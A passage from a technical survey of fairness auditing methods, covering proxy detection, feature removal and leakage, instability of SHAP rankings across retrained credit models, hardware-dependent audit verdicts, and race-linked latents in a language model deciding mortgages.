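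The second check is necessary because an input unrelated to race can improve predictions of race when combined with a related one. Suppose the exempt input equals race plus random noise, and another input equals the same noise with the opposite sign. Adding the two gives race exactly. Removing the exempt input leaves only noise, so a perfect proxy would pass the first check.

In the Chicago model, Yeom and colleagues exempted gang membership, the input most strongly associated with race. Every non-exempt component then had an association below 0.033. They took this as a sign that much of the model's proxy use comes from gang membership. In the Communities and Crime model, exempting any single input made little difference because closely related inputs formed proxies that were almost as strong.

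One objection to the exemption is that it moves the dispute from whether the model uses a proxy to whether the input is justified. Yeom and colleagues argue that gang membership can be exempted because it is a plausible cause of involvement in violence. But the model's input is a police record of gang membership, which may be wrong. In 2019 the Chicago Office of Inspector General found widespread errors in the police department's Gang Arrest Cards, which the department considered its best-verified gang data. The cards designated 135,242 people as gang members, 95% of whom were Black or Latino. The department had no process for telling people about the designation or letting them contest it.

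Chicago's next version of the model used neither gang affiliation nor narcotics arrests, so it is hard to argue that either was necessary. The department ended the program in November 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General also criticized the models for counting arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. A person who was acquitted could still have a higher score because of the arrest, so even an input that predicts the recorded outcome well may not be justified.

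Datta and colleagues accept that their method can't settle whether a particular use is acceptable. Their definition leaves that decision to an outside judge, which they call a "normative judgment oracle". Courts already make such decisions. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company's high-school diploma requirement for promotion because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well.

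An input is difficult to judge when it is relevant to the decision but also reveals race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's observation that criteria relevant to a sound decision can also be reliable proxies for a protected group. The two-cutoff test is still useful because it identifies the inputs that people need to argue about, which in the Chicago model was mainly one of the eight.

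### Models that are not linear

Correlation suits linear models because they can use only straight-line relationships. Correlation missed the "local pocket" in Sharma's experiment. A decision tree could exploit that pocket, but a linear model couldn't if it received the feature as a single number.

Datta and colleagues had already covered decision trees and random forests in 2017. Their method breaks a model's program into intermediate steps, such as checking whether an applicant lives in certain ZIP codes. It measures each step's association with race using a form of mutual information, and its influence as the probability that a decision changes when the step's result is replaced with that of another random person. To count as strongly associated, a step must predict race and race must predict the step. If a model uses ZIP codes only to separate suburbs from cities, and the two are equally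 racially mixed, the test doesn't flag that step, even though a full ZIP code might reveal race.

This approach requires access to the model's code, and its search can miss a group of steps that each have little influence but are influential together. *FlipTest* needs only the model's outputs for chosen records. It can show that similar people from different groups get different results, but establishing which input is responsible takes further tests.

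In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020), Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues extend the exemption to several inputs at once and to models whose inner workings the auditor can't see. They divide the total disparity into a part the exempt inputs explain and a part they don't. Like Yeom and colleagues, they assume that someone has already decided which inputs to exempt.

The measure can detect bias that cancels out on average. Suppose a company shows an advertisement for a programming job only to men with good coding skills and women with poor ones. If half of each group has good skills, men and women see the advertisement equally often, so the decision to show it doesn't correlate with gender. But the company is still keeping the advertisement from the women best qualified for the job.

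However, Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure based only on the recorded data can have all six properties they want. For example, suppose half of applicants pass a skills test, and a hiring model accepts men who pass and women who fail. If the test gives correct results for men and reversed results for women, the model corrects the test's error and hires exactly the skilled applicants of both sexes. If the test is correct for everyone, the same model rejects every skilled woman. The recorded genders, test results and decisions are identical in both cases, so an auditor can tell them apart only by knowing how the test works.

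They therefore offer several approximate measures for when the causes are unknown. One never reports unexplained disparity in a model that has none, but it misses bias that cancels out. Another catches some of that bias but also produces false alarms.

Measuring influence is also harder when the possible proxy is a pattern rather than a single input. Weerts and colleagues suggest changing the proxy while keeping everything else fixed, then checking whether the person's score gets worse. This is simple enough when the proxy is the word "women's" on a résumé. To test skin color in a photograph, the auditor would need pictures of people who differ in skin color but are otherwise identical. Common tools highlight the pixels a model is sensitive to, but they do not solve the problem because the model may be responding to something else in the same part of the face.

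## What happens when flagged features are removed

An auditor who cannot change a feature while holding everything else fixed can remove it and check whether the gap between groups shrinks. Lenders do this one input at a time in drop-one analysis, and researchers have done it with whole sets of flagged features. The result depends on whether they retrain the model afterwards.

Suppose a score is the average of two identical features, and the groups differ by one point on both, so their scores also differ by one point. If the auditor switches off one copy by setting it to zero for everyone, the gap falls to half a point. If the auditor instead retrains the model without that copy, the model can double the weight on the other one and restore the full gap. Switching a feature off tests how much the existing model relies on it, but whether a retrained model would reproduce the gap matters more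 to a lender that plans to delete the feature permanently.

### The cancer-site classifier

Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, tested a model that reads pathology reports and identifies where in the body a cancer began. They used 3.5 million reports from six US cancer registries. A neural network turns each report into 400 numbers, called features, and a second model made of decision trees uses them to choose among 70 sites. The researchers could not connect the features to particular phrases or tissue patterns.

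Pathology reports do not state a patient's race, but their wording may reflect it. To find which features reflect race, the researchers trained another decision-tree model to predict it from the same 400 numbers. They then ranked each model's features by importance, a measure of how much a feature improves the model's accuracy, and compared the top 50 from each.

Twelve features appeared in both lists. Two unrelated rankings would share about six on average, and 12 or more only about 1% of the time. The overlap is therefore probably not due to chance, although some features may be useful for predicting almost anything.

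The importance scores in each model add up to 100%. Shivanna and colleagues set a cutoff of 10% of the race model's total. If the shared features accounted for more than that, the researchers would treat them as a possible route for racial information to affect the site predictions. They made the same comparison for five models that each detect a single type of cancer.

| Cancer model | Features shared with race model | Share of race model's importance | Share of cancer model's importance |
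|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 sites | 12 | 6.49% | 40.34% |
| Ovarian | 13 | 5.88% | 7.34% |
| Prostate | 9 | 5.24% | 2.35% |
| Colon | 10 | 4.68% | 1.26% |
| Lung | 8 | 3.56% | 2.39% |
| Breast | 7 | 3.02% | 87.89% |

No model reaches the 10% cutoff, which the researchers describe as a rule of thumb. A cutoff of 5% would have flagged three of the six.

The cutoff also does not include the measure in the last column. In the breast cancer model, the shared features account for only 3% of feature importance when predicting race but 88% when predicting cancer. Shivanna and colleagues interpret the similar imbalance in the 70-site model as a sign that the shared features are mainly clinical. That is plausible, but a model that relies heavily on a feature weakly linked to race can still treat groups differently, as the biased Chicago model did with narcotics arrests.

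The race model itself is a bigger weakness. It was right 84% of the time, but 84.2% of the reports came from White patients, so labeling everyone White would have been just as accurate. Its ranking of features is a poor guide to which ones carry information about the smaller groups.

### The sweep from 5% to 15%

Although the overlap was below the cutoff, the researchers removed the shared features as a check. They started with the features most important to the race model and removed from 5% to 15% of that model's feature importance, retraining the site model at each level. They did not change the neural network that produces the 400 numbers.

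They measured performance by accuracy and by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the 70 sites and so counts rare cancers as much as common ones. To measure gaps between racial groups, they compared the share of reports assigned to each site, the share of true cases found (recall) and the share of false positives, then averaged over the sites.

| Race importance removed | Features removed | Accuracy and macro-F1 | Gaps between racial groups |
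|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Baseline | 0.019 in assignments, 0.52 in recall, 0.002 in false positives |
| About 5% | 9 | Macro-F1 slightly higher | Slightly smaller |
| 6.49% | 12 | Essentially the baseline | Essentially the baseline |
| Levels from 7% to 15% | 12 | No further change possible | No further change possible |

At every level, accuracy and macro-F1 stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the baseline, and no gap changed by more than 0.007. The gaps shrank slightly when the researchers removed nine features but were back to about their original size when they removed all 12.

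The last row follows from the totals. The 12 features account for only 6.49% of the race model's importance, so levels of 7% and 15% remove the same features. The sweep covers a wide range of cutoffs but only a few different models.

A change of 0.007 would be about 1% of the recall gap, so the 12 features do not explain that gap. The same change would be more than a third of the gap in assignments. Some of the recall gap may be noise. The group "other" had about 1,100 reports in the results by race, or roughly 16 per site, so one misclassified report at a typical site would change the group's recall there by about six points.

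Although the averages were stable, performance also changed for small groups. When the researchers removed all 12 features, macro-F1 changed by at most 1.1 points for White, Black and Asian patients, but it rose by about 2.1 points for Native patients and fell by about 6.5 for the group "other".

After the removal, four other features appeared in both top-50 lists and held 6.55% of the race model's importance, slightly more than the original 12 had. Shivanna and colleagues conclude that information about race is spread thinly over many features, which can reveal race together even when each is weak individually. They write in the abstract that the features can be used "without significant demographic bias", but the evidence supports only the article's more cautious description of the removal as a stress test of one possible route.

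### Removing named concepts

A similar experiment examined gender instead of race and used named features. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, studied a concept bottleneck model that identifies which of 200 activities, such as frying or pedaling, a person in a photograph is doing. The model first scores the picture on a list of concepts, such as "kettle" or "necktie", and then makes its prediction from those scores alone. The language model GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scored the pictures on them. After filtering, the list had 1,976 concepts.

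To find concepts linked to gender, the researchers trained the same kind of model to predict gender and ranked the concepts by weight. The top ten for men included "a necktie" and "a surgeon" but also "clay" and "a mat". The top ten for women included "a blouse" and "a nurse" but also "a goal" and "a mixer". They used the 50 highest-ranked concepts as one removal list.

A second list contains the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most strongly associated with gender. Unlike the list of 50, which depends on patterns in the photographs, this list depends on what the words mean.

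Tong and colleagues measured fairness by bias amplification, which is the bias a model adds to what is already in the data. They tested how well someone could guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicted, and then from the true activity, after adding enough random errors to the true activities to match the model's performance. Bias amplification is the difference between the two success rates.

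Removing the biased concepts and retraining the model did not improve fairness. Keeping the original model and switching the concepts off only during prediction helped a little. The table also includes two methods that remove no concept from the list.

| Version | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| 46 concepts switched off (language model's ratings) | About 40.9% | About 7.9% |
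| 50 concepts switched off (weight in predicting gender) | About 40.9% | About 7.7% |
| Only the strongest scores kept for each picture | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training | 40.1% | 6.9% |

Adversarial training uses a second model to predict gender from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when the predictions are correct. It reduced bias amplification more than twice as much as switching off 50 concepts, but it also lowered accuracy more. Tong and colleagues advise against removing concepts when gender labels are available for adversarial training.

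### Leakage

Tong and colleagues think retraining failed because of leakage, meaning that the remaining concepts still carry information about gender. Suppose kettles appear in 10% of pictures of men and 10% of pictures of women. Knowing whether a picture contains a kettle then doesn't help predict gender. But CLIP gives a score, not a yes or no, and pictures without a kettle might average 0.16 for men and 0.18 for women because of other things in the scene. The model can use that difference. Each score adds only a little information about gender, but 1,930 concepts remain after 46 are removed, and the total may be large.

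Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using mutual information, written I. If C is the true presence of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and A is another concept, leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; A) > I(C; A).

In the kettle example, the other concept is gender, and the right side is zero while the left side is not. A necktie is different because its actual presence reveals gender. An auditor who removes "necktie" but leaves "tie rack" may get the same disappointing result from ordinary correlation, without leakage in this strict sense.

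In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly labeled a picture "frying" using 332 concepts, led by sensible ones such as "a stove". When the researchers kept only the 25 largest contributions, the prediction changed to "cooking", so the other 307, though individually small, had together changed the result. Keeping only the strongest scores for each picture and retraining reduced bias without lowering accuracy, which fits the leakage explanation.

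*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a way to measure leakage. The auditor predicts the outcome from the concepts least related to it, once using their true values and once using the model's scores for them. If the scores predict better, they contain information that the true values do not. Replacing the outcome with gender would turn this into a test for gender leakage.

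Eliminating leakage entirely can make a model less useful because, as Espinosa Zarlenga points out, concept lists are usually incomplete. A model that must recognize reptiles but has no concept for scales can get the missing information through leakage. This is a problem for a bias audit because a model can recover gender in the same way after someone deletes the obvious concepts.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tests removal in a case where the source of the error is known. In a standard set of bird pictures, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, so models learn to rely on the background. Six people marked the background concepts for removal. In one type of model, accuracy for the group with the worst results (such as waterbirds on land) fell from 25.8% to 13.9% after removal alone and rose only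 to 33.2% after ordinary retraining. The retrained model had replaced concepts such as "beach" and "forest" with "water" and "bamboo".

Enouen and Galhotra did better by using the removed concepts to correct the training data. They gave more weight to pictures with unusual backgrounds and altered some others, so that the background no longer predicted the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy rose to 51.9%, although results varied widely between sessions. Their method resembles Yang and Dobbie's use of race when estimating weights, since both need the unwanted information during training to keep it out of the predictions.

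### When the gap survives

Removing a list of features may leave others that carry the same information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, therefore tried to remove race from all of a model's features at once. They used six image models and chest X-rays from a large US hospital. They subtracted from each feature the part that a linear formula could predict from race, then retrained a linear classifier to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart.

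The gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups fell only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing information about heart failure and atrial fibrillation instead, two conditions correlated with race, widened the gap to 0.079. The classifier had lost information it needed, and the loss affected some groups more than others. A nonlinear model could still use the features to distinguish Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.91, so the test shows only that linear use of race did not cause the gap.

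As with age in Ritvij Sharma's retinal models, a characteristic could be strongly encoded without being heavily relied on. Sex was the easiest characteristic to predict from the features, with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered the average AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the average AUC for the findings by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 characteristics tested.

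Kim and colleagues think the gap comes mainly from real differences between the groups in how often findings occur and what they look like, plus noise in the smaller groups. The share of patients with a finding differed by up to 20 percentage points between racial groups. But disease probably doesn't explain all the racial information in such models. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which compares 13 ways of detecting such information in medical images, looked at patients with the same diagnosis in another X-ray collection. On average, 6.3 of the 13 methods still flagged race. Without three methods that flag everything, the average was 3.3 of ten.

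If outcomes really do differ, removing all information about the group can create a new gap. When a model assigns the positive label equally often in two groups, their error rates must satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates and π₀ and π₁ are the true shares of positive cases. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a disease, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

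Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested the removal of group information on seven prediction tasks, after deleting half the positive cases from one group to make the difference between groups larger. In a Dutch dataset, the removal cut the gap in positive predictions from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. The error gap grew in four of the seven tasks and shrank in the other three. An auditor could therefore call the same removal a success or a failure, depending on which gap they measure.

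Inaccurate labels can also preserve a gap after a flagged feature is removed. Suppose a disease affects 20% of each of two groups, but doctors record it in 20% of one and 12% of the other. A model trained on those records can reproduce the eight-point difference through any features that distinguish the groups. If one is removed, the model can still use the rest, and an auditor who checks its predictions against the same records won't detect the error.

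### When the gap falls

Even if removing a feature narrows the gap in that example, the problem began with the doctors' omissions, and the feature was one way for the model to reproduce them. Overlapping features make the cause of the gap even harder to identify, as they do in drop-one analysis.

A gap can also fall because the model gets worse. A model with no features gives everyone the same score, so its scores have no gap. Sharma compared adjustments to the education feature in the California census data with adding random noise to it. Enough noise lowered the highest regional share about as much as the best adjustments did, but it also removed everything education had contributed to the income model's accuracy. Auditors can make a similar comparison by removing other features that are just as important to the model but only weakly linked to race. If this lowers the gap as much as removing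 the flagged features did, the link to race probably isn't the reason.

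## Retraining the same credit model

A lender can retrain a model on the same data and inputs and get a different count of the race-correlated inputs the model relies on. Auditors often measure reliance with SHAP values. Each applicant has one SHAP value per input, and these add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that applicant and its average prediction. The auditor averages each input's absolute SHAP values over all applicants, ranks the inputs by this average, and counts the race-correlated ones above a cutoff.

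*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) puts the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data at about 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. A strong correlation is expected because income is the denominator of the ratio. In the paper's illustration, a lender trains the model 20 times, changing only the random seed. Income is the most important input in about half of the runs, and debt-to-income ratio is the most important in the other half.

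Suppose income has a correlation of −0.24 with race, as at the first invented lender, and debt-to-income ratio has a correlation of 0.17. An auditor counts inputs that have a correlation with race of at least 0.2 in absolute value and at least 10% of the model's total importance. In one training run, income has 15% of the importance and debt-to-income ratio has 6%, so the count includes only income. In the next run, the two percentages are reversed, and the count includes neither.

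### How the first split affects later ones

Many credit models are boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the previous ones. To choose a split, the training program compares how much splitting on each input would reduce those errors.

Income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so they may be almost equally useful for the first split. The program often trains each tree on a random sample of the records, and which input it chooses can depend on that sample. If the first tree splits on income, it corrects some errors that either input could have explained, which makes both less useful to the second tree.

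In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the same three researchers argue that the remaining errors slightly favor income because the first tree captured only part of its signal. Later trees therefore also split on income more often, and the model underuses debt-to-income ratio. This isn't obvious, since the first tree has also used up part of what income could contribute. To test the argument, the researchers used five equally important inputs with correlations of 0.9. The top input's share of the importance kept growing as they added trees to a single model, but it stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results.

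For two inputs with correlation ρ and a model with T trees, Caraker and colleagues estimate the number of splits on each as

first input chosen: T / (2 − ρ²)

other input: T(1 − ρ²) / (2 − ρ²).

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.8, the first input gets about 74 splits and the other about 26. The formula exaggerates the effect at high correlations. At 0.9, it predicts 5.3 times as many splits for the first input as for the other, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

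XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, produces the same model every time if the lender turns off random sampling. This makes a single audit reproducible but doesn't show which input matters more. When the researchers removed all other randomness and trained each model on a different sample of the data, the rankings of the inputs still changed.

### Three properties that conflict

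Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking of collinear features cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every training run.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose one run gives income more importance than debt-to-income ratio, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. To be stable, the ranking must also put income first for the second run, but to be faithful, it must put debt-to-income ratio first for that run. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program.

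The only assumption is that both orders occur among the trained models. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable if training involves randomness and treats the features alike, and if swapping the two features would not change the statistical pattern of the data. Each order then occurs in half of the runs. Income and debt-to-income ratio aren't strictly interchangeable, so for them one half is an approximation that holds only if their importance is similar.

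### The audit theorem

Caraker and colleagues apply this result to audits that use SHAP to look for proxies. Suppose a model uses two collinear features, only one of which is a proxy for a protected attribute, and the difference in their average importance is small compared with how much that difference varies between training runs. An auditor who examines one trained model and flags the proxy if it outranks the other feature will flag it about half the time. Two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree about half the time.

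The theorem does not cover features of clearly different importance, even if they are strongly correlated. It also does not cover plain correlations with race, which stay the same when the lender retrains on the same data.

For features of unequal importance, the researchers estimate how often a run reverses the usual order as

flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Δ is the average difference in importance, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across runs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% when Δ is zero, 31% when Δ is half of σ, 16% when they are equal, and about 2% when Δ is twice σ. In practice, near-ties were often more stable than this. Among 674 pairs of correlated features whose Δ was less than half of σ, the formula predicted an average flip rate of 40%, but the actual rate was 18%. "Coin flip", the researchers' phrase for such audits, therefore describes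 the worst case better than the typical one.

In their own credit experiments, how often two correlated features swapped places in the ranking depended heavily on their relative importance. In simulated data, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped places in only 8% of cases. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and never swapped, because one was clearly more important. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and their order was also stable because age contributed about three times as much.

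Two audits can disagree without either auditor having made a mistake. One model may rely more on ZIP code and the other more on income, and SHAP can measure each model's reliance correctly. A regulator who wants to know what the deployed model uses should audit that model. The result is misleading only if the regulator treats it as a lasting fact about the lender's data or method, because retraining could change it.

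Unstable rankings can also affect what lenders tell applicants. US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit, and some may take them from SHAP rankings. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, that had correlations of 0.7 with one another. They trained 25 models and found that for 43% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used.

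### How common unstable rankings are

To see how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 XGBoost models on each. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. The researchers called a dataset unstable if the flip rate was above 10% for any such pair, meaning that at least three of the 20 models put the pair in the less common order. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%.

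They describe 68% as a conservative lower bound because 20 runs can easily miss an unstable pair. If the true flip rate is 10%, the survey has a statistical power of 32%, so it would detect the pair only about a third of the time. The power is about 60% if the true rate is 15%. (One passage gives 60% as the power for a rate of 10%, but the detailed calculation supports 32%.)

However, the survey can also overstate instability. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% would be classed as unstable about 7.5% of the time, and one pair classed as unstable is enough for the whole dataset to count as unstable. With 20 independent pairs like this, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%. This may partly explain why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of smaller ones. The 68% is therefore not a firm lower bound, and it doesn't mean that 68% of audits would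 give unreliable results.

The share of unstable pairs is more useful to an auditor. In a separate test, 10 of 91 pairs (11%) were unstable in the Adult census data, and 2,975 of 7,875 (38%) were unstable in Communities and Crime, where many inputs overlap.

Stronger correlation doesn't always mean more flips. The researchers studied a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of tumor cells, where "worst" means the largest values in a sample.

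| Pair of measurements | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Some of this instability came from testing each model on different records. When every model was tested on the same records, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

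In a simulation of credit refusals, the share of stated reasons that changed between models also didn't rise steadily with correlation. It was 20% at a correlation of 0.3, zero at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. Caraker and colleagues attribute this to differences in the inputs' importance, which were large enough at moderate correlations to keep the inputs in the same order. An auditor therefore can't identify the unstable inputs from correlations alone.

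It is also unclear how different two features must be for their order to be stable. The researchers report a 48% flip rate in one simulation where the correlation was 0.9 and the features' true effects differed by 0.2, but no flips in a finer-grained test with the same correlation and difference.

### Averaging 25 models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models independently and averaging each feature's importance across them, a method they call DASH. The full version also varies the training settings and selects models that use different features, but they found that changing only the random seed worked about as well on simulated data with correlations of 0.9. Adding more trees to one model made the rankings less reproducible.

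Averaging across retrained models can leave some features unranked relative to each other. If two features are equally important, their averages converge, and the auditor reports a tie. A lender could then say that income and debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main risk factors, instead of naming whichever happened to rank first.

Training 25 models costs 25 times as much as training one, and even 25 may be too few. To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5%, Caraker and colleagues estimate that the number of models must be at least

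M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

This gives about 11 models when Δ is half of σ, 25 when it is about a third, and 120 when it is 0.15 of σ. No number of models is enough when the features are exactly equal, so the auditor has to accept a tie. To save money, the researchers suggest starting with five models and training more only if some pairs are still undecided. They estimate that this would take about 12 models on average.

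In one simulation, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. In another, it fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. For worst perimeter and worst area, the hardest pair in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 probably used the same models. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120.

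Averaging changes only the explanation. The lender still uses one model to make decisions, and that model may rely heavily on ZIP code even if the average model doesn't. An auditor who wants to assess both the deployed model and the lender's training method needs to report both sets of figures.

### A count based on five unstable inputs

Suppose five inputs pass the cutoff for correlation with race, and each independently exceeds an importance cutoff in half of the training runs. The count of race-correlated inputs that the model relies on then averages 2.5, with a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.1.

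| Inputs counted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 3% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 16% | 3% |

Five inputs correlate with race throughout, but two training runs give different counts about 75% of the time and flag exactly the same inputs only about 3% of the time. A lender could retrain the model, see the count fall from four to one, and announce an improvement that was due to chance.

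Collinear inputs are unlikely to pass the cutoff independently, because when one gains importance the other tends to lose it. Suppose the five inputs include two pairs in which exactly one member passes in each run. Each pair always adds one to the count, so the total is two or three, depending on the fifth input. The average is still 2.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.5. The count looks stable even though the inputs that pass keep changing.

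Averaging importance over 25 models may not stabilize a count like this one. An input that passes in half of the runs has a typical importance at the cutoff. If its importance varies symmetrically around that value, the average over 25 models will also be above the cutoff half the time. Reporting the share of runs in which each input passes, or averaging the count itself, would be more useful. With five such inputs that vary independently, the average count over 25 runs has a standard deviation of only about 0.2.

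### Running the same model on different hardware

An audit result can change even if nobody retrains the model, because different chips and software round numbers differently as they calculate. A tiny change in a score can turn an approval into a refusal if the applicant is close to the threshold.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how much this affects fairness audits. They kept the trained model, records, decision threshold and audit code fixed and varied how the computer did the calculations. They used four public datasets:

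- income in the 2018 census survey for California
- employment in the same survey
- California applications for home-purchase loans in 2018
- hospital readmissions of patients with diabetes.

The researchers tested logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees and two language models (4 billion and 24 billion parameters) on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Their audits compared outcomes between groups, such as racial groups or men and women, and did not count features. Some verdicts depended on whether a gap exceeded 0.05, and others on statistical tests or on which model ranked as fairest or most accurate. They also applied the four-fifths rule, the 80% threshold from US employment law.

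Changing only the arithmetic had very little effect. A common faster setting that rounds numbers to about three significant digits changed 41 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on one NVIDIA chip and 39 on another. Only 22 of the changed decisions were the same on both chips, so the hardware partly determined who was affected. None of the 312 audit verdicts across all the models changed. When Zhang and Chu weighted the census records to represent California's population, one verdict changed, but its gap was already 0.04999, almost exactly at the cutoff.

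They also tested the low-precision settings that companies use to run models more cheaply. These settings changed 29 of the 312 verdicts, including 14 rankings of the models, but none under the four-fifths rule. The arithmetic alone may not explain these changes, because the settings can also round the model's stored weights and may require different software. For every pass-or-fail verdict that changed, the gap was close enough to 0.05 that a different sample of people could also have changed the result.

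The clearest case was the larger language model's predictions of who was employed. Switching the model to FP8, a low-precision format, raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54% and reduced the gap between men and women from 0.057 to 0.042, below the 0.05 cutoff. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that FP8 selected as many people as before, the gap was 0.054 and the model failed again. It had passed mainly because it selected more people, so the result doesn't show that FP8 is fairer.

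Retraining had a larger effect than changing the arithmetic. The table compares the two for the small neural network, leaving out the rankings.

| What changed | Decisions changed per dataset | Verdicts changed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0 to 31 | 0 |
| Low-precision settings | 8 to 860 | 5 |
| Retraining with a new seed | 1,587 to 2,594 | 6 |

The new seed changed 3.4% to 8.0% of decisions, depending on the dataset. All six changed verdicts came from statistical tests, and no gap crossed the 0.05 cutoff. This comparison uses one retrained network per dataset, so another seed might change more or fewer verdicts.

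A company could exploit these differences by choosing a numerical setting under which its model passes. Zhang and Chu therefore recommend that the auditor, not the company, decide in advance which settings to test, and report the full range of results. Such testing can be slow. On one NVIDIA chip, the smaller language model took 4.3 times as much computing time with standard 32-bit arithmetic as with the faster setting.

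## Race-linked features inside language models

An auditor of a lender's credit model can count features from its fixed list of inputs. A language model reads text, which can reveal race through a name, a college or a turn of phrase, so the auditor has to extract a list of features from the model's internal activity. Studies of mortgages, medicine and job stereotypes suggest that a count of these features can mislead, because a feature that correlates with race may have no effect on the output, and racial information may be spread over many features even when the count is low.

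### How a sparse autoencoder produces latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because one number can mix several unrelated concepts, and one concept can involve many numbers (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*).

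A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list in a more readable form. If x is the list for one token, the autoencoder calculates

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list, a. Each entry in a is the activity of one of the autoencoder's learned features, usually called latents. The function σ sets weak and negative entries to zero, so only a few latents are active at once. The second line, the decoder, approximates x by adding up the active latents' directions, each scaled by the latent's activity. Each latent's direction is a fixed column of W₂.

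Training looks for the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ that minimize

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the latents' activities).

*SteerRM* (2026) gives this standard formula. The first term penalizes poor copies of the model's activity, the second penalizes heavy use of latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Race does not appear in the formula, so a latent for race will form only if it helps to copy the activity well without heavy use of latents.

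A latent has a separate activity for each token, so the auditor first reduces these values to one number per text, such as the highest. The auditor can then correlate that number with race, as with any input column. Alternatively, the auditor can train a model to predict race from all the latents and rank the latents by their weights in that model. Autoencoders often have about 16,000 latents per layer, so chance flags are a serious problem. With 1,000 texts and a cutoff of 0.1 on |r|, about 25 latents with no link to race would pass.

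### The mortgage experiment

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by two researchers at the Bank of England, tested Google's 48-layer model Gemma-3-12B-IT on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model approved 27.13% of the Black-name applications and 27.27% of the White-name ones. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name.

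The researchers then looked for race in the latents of layers 12, 24, 31 and 41, using autoencoders that Google had published. For each latent, they fitted

activity = constant + β × (Black name) + credit score, loan-to-value ratio, income, loan amount and county

and ranked the latents by the size of β. Because the applications in a pair have identical credit details, the controls mainly reduce noise. None of the latents at the top of the ranking had a recognizable connection with race.

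This is not quite an audit count of zero, because some latents did differ in activity between the two sets of names. Their meanings had nothing to do with race, but a count based on correlation might have flagged some of them. Ranking latents by β could also give a different order from ranking them by correlation, because β is in each latent's own units. Suppose one latent is 2 units more active for Black names and has a standard deviation of 40, while another is 0.5 units more active and has a standard deviation of 1. The first has the larger β, but its correlation with race is 0.025, compared with 0.25 for the second.

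### Steering the mortgage decisions

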